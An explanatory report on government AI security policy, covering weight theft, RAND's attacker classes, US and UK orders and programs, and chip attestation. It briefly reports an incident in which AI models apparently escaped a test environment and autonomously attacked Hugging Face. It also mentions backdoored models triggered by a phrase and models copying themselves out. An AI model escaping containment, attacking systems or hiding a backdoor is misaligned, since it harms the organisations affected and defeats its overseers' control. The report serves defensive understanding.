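# Government work on AI security: protecting chips, computation and data centers, and sharing threat information

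## What governments want to protect, and from whom

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems against theft, tampering, disruption and misuse. Companies that build these systems have always had a commercial reason to care about it. Governments began to treat it as a national security issue when officials and researchers came to expect that frontier models (the most capable at a given time) could help attackers break into computer networks or develop biological weapons.

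A model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Much government policy on AI security concerns the weights, the machines that hold them and the people who can access those machines.

### From the chip to the application

An AI system depends on a series of layers, often called the AI stack: chips, servers, data centers, cloud software, data, models and applications. When a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge letters, for example, as many as six organizations can be involved, including the hospital. The hospital buys the assistant from a small software firm. The assistant sends each request to an AI developer's model, which runs on servers the developer rents from a cloud company, in a building that may belong to another firm. A chip designer supplies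 the chips and their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware.

Inside the data center, accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, do the heavy calculation. Each group of accelerators sits in a server with an ordinary processor, the host, which feeds them data and instructions. A separate management network lets engineers start, update and shut down the machines remotely. The weights, the patient's details and the commands that control the machines take different paths through this equipment.

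| Moment | Weights | User data | Control commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any request | Encrypted file in the data center's storage | In the hospital's records | An engineer's order to start the model crosses the management network |
| Loading | Pass through the host into the memory of several accelerators | Still at the hospital | The host tells each accelerator which part of the model to load |
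| Request arrives | In accelerator memory | Crosses the internet encrypted; the developer's server decrypts it | The developer's software checks the account and picks a group of chips |
| Calculation | In accelerator memory, unencrypted on an ordinary machine | In the same memory, also unencrypted | The host queues the calculations |
| Reply | Stay in memory for the next request | The letter returns to the hospital; a copy may stay in a log | The software frees the chips |

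The calculation step is hard to protect. Encryption can cover a stored file or a message in transit, but an ordinary chip calculates with unencrypted numbers, so an intruder who controls the host may be able to read both the weights and the patient's details while the model is running. The last column matters just as much, because someone who can issue commands on the management network may be able to copy the weights, swap them for others or switch the service off without breaking any encryption. If the assistant is an agent, a model that can take actions such as booking appointments or running programs, its output also becomes a control command for another system.

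Rented servers are only one of the places where model weights are stored. Developers also need the weights for training, research and internal use, and sometimes install them on a customer's own machines. Lisa Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, that some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

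Security engineers classify threats by which of three properties they harm: confidentiality, integrity or availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting frontier models, adopts all three as its objectives. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, such as a model's weights or a patient's diagnosis. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission. An attacker can violate a model's integrity without stealing anything, for example by slipping doctored examples into the training data so that the model behaves well until a certain phrase appears and then writes faulty code. Availability means that the system works when people need it. A hospital that relies on an AI assistant loses it when the data center goes offline.

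These goals conflict. Weights are safest on a machine with no outside connection, but customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour.

Three cryptographic tools appear in most of the proposed defenses. Encryption scrambles data with a key, a long secret number, so that only someone with the right key can read them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that yields the same string. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a hash with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the owner signed exactly that hash. In the hospital's case, the developer encrypts the stored weights and signs their hash, and the server recomputes the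 hash and checks the signature before loading the weights. Encryption protects the weights' confidentiality, while the hash and signature protect their integrity. None of the three keeps a service running, and encryption and signatures stop providing protection if an attacker obtains the secret keys.

### The four threats

The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026), a call for information that accompanied a new research program, lists four things a successful attack could involve, the first of which is theft of models. The usual reference on model theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (May 2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organization. They explain that weights in particular attract thieves because a rival without them would need the computing power, data and research that went into a frontier model to rebuild it. Someone who has the weights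 needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). As Thiergart pointed out, the thief can also remove the safety training. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights.

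Model weights are a single large object that a company can lock up. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that research methods are harder to guard, because they sit in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can pass them on in a short conversation. They are also worth stealing, because between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

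The second threat is the compromise of sensitive data that AI systems process, such as the hospital's letters. The third is any attempt to change how a system behaves or to disrupt its service. Thiergart expects such sabotage to matter more as developers use AI to automate their own research, because a state whose models already match its rival's has little need to steal them but may gain a great deal by slowing the rival down. If covert damage to a training run had only a gradual effect at first, it could waste computing power for a long time before anyone noticed. A less subtle attacker might physically attack the data center.

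The fourth threat is that deployed autonomous agents compromise systems and security measures. This happened in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, in *AISN #78*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety). Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that the models had broken out of a testing environment. Defenders therefore have to treat the model as a possible insider. Thiergart and colleagues do so in principle. They note that many defenses against state attackers would also hold back a model that tried to copy itself to an outside system, but their first draft contains no measures specific to that case.

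### Ranking the attackers

How much protection a developer needs depends on who might attack it. In 2024, RAND set out five classes of attacker, defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 can likely stop attackers of the third class and below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the classes unchanged in 2026.

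| Class and level | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
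| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Insiders fit awkwardly in the third class. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a crime syndicate but already has access. RAND grouped the two because stopping either takes a similar investment. The budgets also understate what states can do, since they leave out tools and access that an intelligence service has already developed and can reuse.

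To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and searched the literature for attacks that had worked in practice. It listed 38 routes to the weights in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 on how feasible it was for each class of attacker. RAND placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. Eight routes were likely infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for one or both of the others, so a company that plans only for criminals can miss them.

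The levels get demanding quickly. SL1 is good office practice, such as multifactor authentication. At SL2, the weights stay on servers and off personal devices. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, and even authorized staff must access the weights through software that makes copying hard. SL4 requires four layers and limits, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave. SL5 requires eight layers and, except for production use, keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

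The lower levels of this scale are better supported than the upper ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 itself is defined only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most such operations. The scale also covers only the theft or copying of weights, so a company could reach SL4 and still be vulnerable to poisoned training data or a long outage.

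A newer difficulty is that the classes are defined by numbers of people and dollars, while AI changes what a given number of people can do. The mid-2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from the discovery of a software flaw to a confirmed working attack at 9.7 months in 2022 and ten hours now. If that is even roughly right, a budget in the second class buys more than it did when the experts gave their scores.

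### What level have developers reached?

No frontier developer's security level is public, so the available ratings are outsiders' estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with the security staff of AI companies, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures at Anthropic closer to SL4. The lapses it lists suggest that even this estimate is too high. In April 2026 a group of unauthorized users got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day of its limited release. The month before, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. Neither incident involved stolen weights,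 but SL3 is supposed to cover suppliers and insiders.

Company policies are similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers its security standard was meant to stop: criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list by excluding sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. RAND's third class includes senior research staff, so the standard required less protection against insiders than SL3.

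The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. The lack of documented thefts is only modest reassurance, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

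Moving from SL3 to SL5 therefore means going from stopping criminals to stopping a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Their design would decrypt weights only inside the accelerator and run only signed code there. Commercial chips do not yet meet all the design's requirements, and new hardware features take years to develop.

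### Why companies might spend too little

The economic case for government involvement is that a developer bears only part of the damage when its defenses fail. Suppose a security measure costs C and lowers the chance of a theft by p, and a theft would cost the company F and everyone else S. The company gains from the measure if C is less than p × F, while the country as a whole gains if C is less than p × (F + S). A company that considers only its own finances will not buy a measure whose cost falls between those two amounts, even though the country would benefit. Suppose, for example, that a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. A $300 million measure that cuts the risk by ten percentage points would reduce the company's expected losses by only $200 million, but the country's by $1.2 billion.

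Competition makes C larger, because strict security slows research. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, and argues that this misaligns companies' incentives. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that even a safety-minded company should not adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals are setting the pace. Anthropic (2026) made a similar argument when it revised its safety framework in February. According to GovAI's summary, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

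The reply is that F is already very large. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. A company worth that much because of its models hardly needs a government to tell it to protect them. Senior security staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, which suggests that they take the highest security level seriously.

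This reply is convincing when the thieves would become competitors. It works less well for an intelligence service that steals a model to hack its adversaries' networks, because the service takes no customers and the company may never learn of the theft. In that case F is small and S could be very large, and SL4 and SL5 exist to stop these attackers. Money would not solve every problem, though. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting of staff can keep out a top state's agents, and suggest that developers may need government help or new legal authority.

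People who accept the argument disagree about the remedy. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Thiergart proposed incentives, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a given level of security. The UK government left the question open in its call for information, asking who would buy better security and how much investment the threats justify.

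## What the US and UK governments have ordered

Since mid-2025 the US and UK governments have issued several plans and orders on AI security. Nearly all are instructions to officials. Companies take part by choice or because they want to sell to the government.

### The Action Plan and the June 2026 memorandum

The American measures began with the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan is mainly about keeping the American lead in AI, partly by removing regulation, and its security recommendations are scattered throughout. It recommends that defense, homeland security, intelligence and standards officials help leading developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also recommends that the government write technical standards for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use, and set up a center through which operators of critical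 infrastructure share information on AI threats. Shorter items propose chips that can verify their location and a hackathon in which researchers look for weaknesses in AI systems. The plan names lead agencies for most of this work but sets no deadlines and places no duty on any company.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which turned some of these ideas into assignments with deadlines for the national security agencies. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. It defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems across the whole AI stack, "from design through deployment". The stack runs from chips and data labeling to finished applications, so the term covers far more than the theft of weights. The memorandum also treats suppliers as a possible threat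 to availability. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

Four of its assignments bear directly on security.

| Section | Who must act | What they must produce | Due in 2026 | Does it bind companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4(b) | The president's science adviser and the budget director, with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA | A roadmap for computing power, which should include high-security facilities and an AI test range | September 3 | No |
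| 4(c) | The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA | Partnerships with companies to secure the most advanced AI | October 3 | No, only "willing" companies take part |
| 5(e) | The intelligence director, the Pentagon and the NSA | A joint strategy and baseline security practices for national security agencies | October 3 | Only if contracts repeat them |
| 5(f) | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the intelligence director | Standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems, including high-security ones | October 3 | Only if contracts repeat them |

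Section 4(b) orders a plan for computing facilities, but construction can't begin until Congress funds it. The facilities would serve government users who need to run large models on classified data. Private developers would benefit only indirectly, for instance if the government designed a data center that could resist a foreign intelligence service and shared the design.

Section 4(c) comes closest to the problem of model theft. It works through the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The memorandum lists what the partnerships may include: sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in which staff play the attacker, help with vetting employees, joint security research that companies could not do alone, better physical and cyber protection of data centers, and the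 kind of technical support that defense contractors already get. Distillation attacks are the only threat it names. Companies cannot buy several of the items on the list. For example, a developer cannot look up whether a job applicant has contacts with a foreign intelligence service. But because the list only says what partnerships "may" include, agencies could satisfy the text by doing one or two of these things with a couple of companies.

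It is hard to tell from outside how much of this the agencies have delivered. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cyber agency CISA published an advisory that accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones (NSA, *News & Highlights*, 2026). The advisory covers the one threat named in section 4(c) and came out before the deadline. In December the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The statement did not name a company, describe the help or mention the memorandum. Some form of partnership therefore exists, but outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA has vetted any employees.

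Officials do not appear to have published the roadmap, the baseline practices or the test methods by early December. This is only weak evidence that they missed their deadlines, because the memorandum requires internal review of the practices and test methods before publication, lets officials classify the test methods, and does not mention publishing the roadmap. Still, a company that wants to match the government's baseline has no published text to work from.

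For companies that sell to the government, the contract provisions matter more than any of the four assignments. Agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors, and waivers last a year at most. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects agencies to turn the policies into contract requirements. Another memorandum gives the NSA more authority inside the government. It makes the NSA's director the national manager of systems that handle classified or military work, with power to issue emergency directives across the government, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. Once the baseline practices exist, the NSA will be well placed to make agencies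 follow them, and the agencies can pass them on to suppliers.

Contracts are an awkward tool for security, though, because the government also uses them to settle other disputes. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on certain military uses of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. The NSA meanwhile obtained exceptions and began using Anthropic's Mythos model experimentally, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). A company in Anthropic's position might well hesitate to show the government where its defenses are weak.

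### Thirty days of early access

On June 2, three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order mostly concerns what AI models can do to other people's computers. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary system of early access.

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking.
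2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get something similar.

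The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Because the tests are classified, a developer depends on the government to learn whether its model qualifies.

The 30-day window was a compromise, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and that he did not want to endanger that lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He added, in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

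EY notes that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already announced voluntary agreements with several developers on May 5 for access to models before release. The order's main change was to have the NSA decide which models matter.

Officials will also be handling models that nobody else outside the developer has seen, so the order makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. It also said the system could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

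A fourth gap opened in August, when the White House told developers that the tests would not include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Early testing may be most useful for these models, because a developer that finds a problem after release can restrict access to a closed model but cannot take back weights that people have already copied. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies were taking part or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, and Defense One could not establish that the system was fully running.

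The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models, so officials cannot use the early-access system as the legal basis for blocking a release. But the wording covers only that section and does not remove powers the government has under other laws.

In June, government action made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and asks how this might affect companies' compliance with the order. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during an export-control dispute.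 The administration later lifted the restrictions. Joining a voluntary program run by the same government is legally optional, but developers will remember this episode when they decide whether to join, so "voluntary" probably overstates how free the choice is.

The rest of the order contains firmer commands, but most of them apply to the government. Within 30 days, CISA had to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' networks, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Prosecutors must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws. The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically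 requested clearinghouse funding for the next budget year.

### The September Accord

On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, but they are the most demanding for developers of any of the agreements. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that an executive order of the same day directed agencies to use the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The NSA now calls its AI Security Center's field "SI security", but the work is still protecting training data, models and the process of building them.

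On December 3 the White House set deadlines for the Accord. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will presumably apply. This order may not matter much if the standards arrive on time and the contracts can be adjusted to them. If the standards are late or vague, each company and its auditor will have to decide what counts as a good control.

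Outside audits could still fill a gap that the June documents left. An auditor with access to staff and systems can check security claims that outsiders currently can't. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on whether they cover protection of the weights as well as model behavior, and on who can read the results.

### Which agency leads?

Several US agencies lead different parts of the work. The NSA decides which models count as covered and works with developers through its AI Security Center. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, made the May agreements on early access. CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps design the early-access system but leads only the work of defending civilian agencies and helping local operators.

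CISA's position looks even weaker in the AI task force that the White House set up in the autumn. Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussions of the group have left the agency out. Experts told Geller that without CISA the group could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. The worry is reasonable, because CISA already deals with many of these operators. An AI developer may have to warn thousands of them about a new kind of attack, and the NSA is less suited to that job because its work is largely secret. CISA may be contributing out of public view, as it did to the September advisory on distillation.

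In August 2026, a report by Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov for the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to instead declare AI a critical infrastructure sector and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The United States has 16 such sectors, including energy and finance. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) sets out the argument that many public and private services now rely on a handful of models, so one attack on the AI stack could disrupt several other sectors at once. In the hospital example, an outage at the AI developer could stop discharge letters at every hospital that uses the same model and disrupt banks and government offices on the same day.

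The proposed sector would cover organizations whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. It would include model designs, weights, data centers, AI chips and the platforms that serve models to customers. Maksimov prefers CISA because it already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that spread from one sector to another.

A designation would give companies access to federal incident response, security software, monitoring systems and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. It would also affect which companies agencies help first when resources are short. None of these services would require a developer to protect its model weights better.

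Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that frontier models would one day count as critical infrastructure, but pointed to several difficulties. The government could cover these models through an existing sector, such as information technology. Other industries, including space and cloud computing, have also argued for sectors of their own. Trying to name one lead agency for AI security would start a turf war, since Commerce and the Treasury have taken prominent roles under Trump.

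The first of these points is the most serious. If existing sectors already cover cloud companies, power suppliers and much of the chip industry, a new AI sector would give many firms two sets of government contacts. The gain for frontier developers would also be modest. They can afford security software and incident response, and section 4(c) lets the NSA offer what they lack, such as help with vetting staff. The proposal makes more sense as a way to protect the people who depend on AI. Somebody has to plan for when a widely used model goes offline, and none of the June documents clearly gives anyone that job.

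### The British program

The UK has focused on research. In January 2026 its government announced a joint program of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT); the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models; and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. The program is meant to develop better ways to protect weights and other sensitive material in the computing systems that train and run advanced AI. An accompanying call for information listed eight areas the program might explore.

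| Research area | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Control what passes between a high-security network and a less trusted one, at speeds AI needs |
| Trusted computing | Give evidence that the hardware, firmware, software, weights and agent components in use are the approved ones |
| Digital rights management | Make weights harder to copy, and check that a system runs exactly the approved weights |
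| Verifiable confidential computing | Protect data during calculation, with better resistance to leaks through side effects such as timing |
| Advanced cryptography | Reduce how much of the data and the model a calculation exposes |
| Monitoring of interconnects | Spot an intruder moving through the fast links between accelerators, servers and storage |
| Observability and telemetry | Collect records from the whole system, so that staff can detect and investigate a break-in |
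| Adversarial machine learning defense | Stop outsiders from learning about a model or its data by sending it queries |

The areas on the list concern protecting model weights as they move through the data center. The first, for example, deals with the conflict between isolating a model and serving customers. A gateway that lets short text answers out but blocks terabytes of weights would ease that conflict considerably. The list is entirely technical and does not cover vetting staff or guarding buildings, both of which appear in section 4(c) of the American memorandum.

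Organizations had until February 28 to reply, in five pages plus annexes. The call offered no contract or funding, and the program imposes no requirements on companies. The government said it would use the replies to refine its research priorities and shape "near-term technical pilot activity", which would test different approaches in a controlled environment. It set no date for the pilots and left open whether it would publish even a summary of the replies.

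The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), which the UK government published on June 8, sets aside £18 million for related work through a Hardware Security R&D Programme. The programme brings government, industry and universities together to turn research into commercial products. Memory security is the only area the plan names for this work. Many attacks trick a program into reading or writing parts of the computer's memory that it should not touch. CHERI, a British technology that the plan promotes, attaches a record to each memory address, stating how far the program may reach from there and what it may do. The processor checks the record at every access and blocks anything the record does not allow.

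Model weights pass through an AI server's host processors on their way to the accelerators, and designs like CHERI could make those processors much harder to break into. These designs would do little to stop an employee who copies the weights with valid credentials. New chip designs also take years to reach data centers, so frontier models would not benefit soon.

Security is a small part of the plan, which mainly aims to build British chip companies. The £18 million is less than 2 percent of the more than £1.1 billion in public and private investment. The government may have more influence as a customer. It intends to spend £750 million on a new AI supercomputer, including £400 million on specialized chips, and says public buyers can set expectations for security as well as performance. For example, if the contracts required suppliers to prove what firmware their chips run, a supplier would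 have a reason to build that feature for all its customers. The plan mentions such expectations only in general terms.

### Should the duties bind companies?

Critics of the governments' reliance on willing companies, including Feldman and colleagues, would not leave security to the companies' own judgment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes possible binding rules. Standards officials, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. This system would be based on how the US government classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences.

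The framework's best argument is its comparison with the Pentagon, which stations its own staff in contractors' factories while a weapon is being built. Outside researchers usually examine an AI developer only after something has gone wrong. A foreign state can steal a model before release, so checks at release come too late to prevent theft. The 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 have the same weakness, because by then the weights have been on the developer's servers throughout training.

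One argument for voluntary work is that requirements could slow companies down. Trump objected that the first draft might do this to American companies competing with China. A rule that took researchers away from their work for months could have that effect, but the objection is weaker for measures such as vetting staff. Another argument is trust, since a developer that expects help when it reports a break-in is likely to report it sooner than one that expects a fine. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies in the early-access system may get closer cooperation on security but also more probing questions about how they built and tested their models. Being able to leave gives companies some protection if those questions go too far.

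The example in the previous section gives a rough idea of how far government help alone can go. The company turned down a $300 million security measure because it would save the company only $200 million. If the government cut the cost by more than $100 million, through vetting, intelligence and shared research, the company would gain from buying the measure. Voluntary partnerships can therefore solve part of the problem without any law. They work less well against foreign spies, whose thefts may cost the company little. The government would have to pay for nearly everything, so a legal duty or much more public money seems hard to avoid.

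A duty also needs a standard that an inspector can check. That is difficult at SL5, the top of RAND's scale, because the experts disagreed about what works there, and no company could obey a law that required it today. It would be practical now to require companies to keep weights off laptops, limit who can copy them and report thefts. The baseline practices that the NSA and others were due to give the White House in October might supply the other requirements, if officials publish them.

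## Chips that prove what they are and what they run

A developer that rents servers may send its model weights to a machine it has never seen. That machine might be running altered firmware, or it might not be the one in the contract. With attestation, the hardware produces a signed statement of what it is and what software it has loaded, and the developer checks the statement before sending anything. The UK research program covers attestation under trusted computing.

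### A key in the silicon

Attestation starts from a root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds a secret key. At manufacture, the maker either writes a random secret permanently into the chip or has the chip generate one internally. Software can have the root of trust sign data but cannot read the key. The maker also issues a certificate, a short signed file stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of a certain model. Certificates usually form a chain, in which the maker's top key signs the certificate for a product line's key, and that key signs the certificates for individual chips' keys. Anyone who has the maker's top public key can check the whole chain.

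The key shows which chip is answering. To show what the chip is running, the machine hashes each piece of software as it starts up, a process called measured boot. It begins with code that the maker fixed in the silicon. That code hashes the first stage of the firmware, records the hash (the "measurement") and only then starts the firmware, which does the same for the next stage, and so on up to the operating system. The measurements go into a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. If m is the latest measurement, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings, the register R changes by this rule:

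new R = H(old R ‖ m)

Suppose an intruder has replaced the second stage. The first stage hashes the replacement before running it, so the register already holds the wrong value when the intruder's code starts. Nobody knows a practical way to add further values that would bring the register back to the expected one. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also restarts the measuring.

Measured boot only records the code that starts. A related technique, secure boot, blocks code that lacks the maker's signature, but it may allow an old signed version with a known flaw. The measurement would reveal the old version, which is one reason to use both.

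Some devices also make their signing key depend on the software they run. NVIDIA's BlueField network cards do this using the DICE standard, according to the blog post *Why Hardware-Attested Credentials for AI Infrastructure* (2026). In DICE, each stage of startup receives a secret computed from the previous stage's secret and the hash of its own code. Altered firmware gets a different secret, so it cannot sign with the approved version's key. The cards also support SPDM, a standard set of messages for requesting a component's certificates and measurements. A common format helps because a server's parts come from many makers.

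### One exchange, step by step

Suppose the developer in the hospital example has stored its encrypted weights with a cloud company and now wants to give one server the decryption key. NVIDIA advises verifying the hardware before releasing such keys. The exchange could go like this:

1. The developer's verification program sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
2. The server creates a temporary pair of keys for this conversation. Its root of trust signs the random number, the temporary public key and the measurements.
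3. The verification program makes the five checks below.
4. If the server passes them all, the program encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it.

| Check | What a pass rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The random number is the one just sent | Someone replayed an old report | The machine changed after it answered |
| The signature is valid | Someone without the key wrote or edited the report | A thief has extracted the key |
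| The certificates lead back to the maker | A counterfeit chip made up its own key | Someone has compromised the maker's signing keys or factory |
| The maker has not revoked any of the certificates | The key is one that the maker knows has leaked | The key has leaked and nobody has noticed |
| The measurements match the expected values | The machine started unapproved or outdated software | The approved software has an unknown flaw |

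The temporary key protects against a compromised server that forwards the random number to an uncompromised machine and passes off that machine's report as its own. The report contains the other machine's temporary key, so the compromised server cannot decrypt what the developer sends back.

An AI server needs at least two such reports, one for the host processor and one for the accelerator, because a report on the processor alone would not cover the accelerator, where the weights and the patient's details sit during calculation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. The Intel chip measures the customer's virtual machine, an isolated software computer, as the host creates it. A separate protected program then turns the measurement into a signed report that outsiders can check.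 The accelerator signs its own report, which the virtual machine must check before trusting the accelerator. Fortanix, a security vendor, calls the joined result composite attestation, because the processor's report includes a cryptographic reference to the accelerator's state.

The expected values usually come from the companies that made the hardware and software, so the developer has to trust those companies to list only sound versions. The lists also need constant upkeep. If a cloud company installs a firmware update before the new measurement is added to the list, healthy servers will fail the check.

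### What a report cannot show

A matching measurement shows that the software is the approved version, but that version may still be unsafe. In August 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents more safely. One visit to a malicious website could give an attacker control of the model server on a developer's machine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026). An untouched copy of the flawed version would have passed any comparison with NVIDIA's original. Once the maker knows about a flaw, a verifier can use attestation to reject every machine that still runs the old version.

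Models have the same problem. NVIDIA presents signed model files as a way to establish trust, but if someone poisoned the training data before the publisher signed the model, the signature will still be valid.

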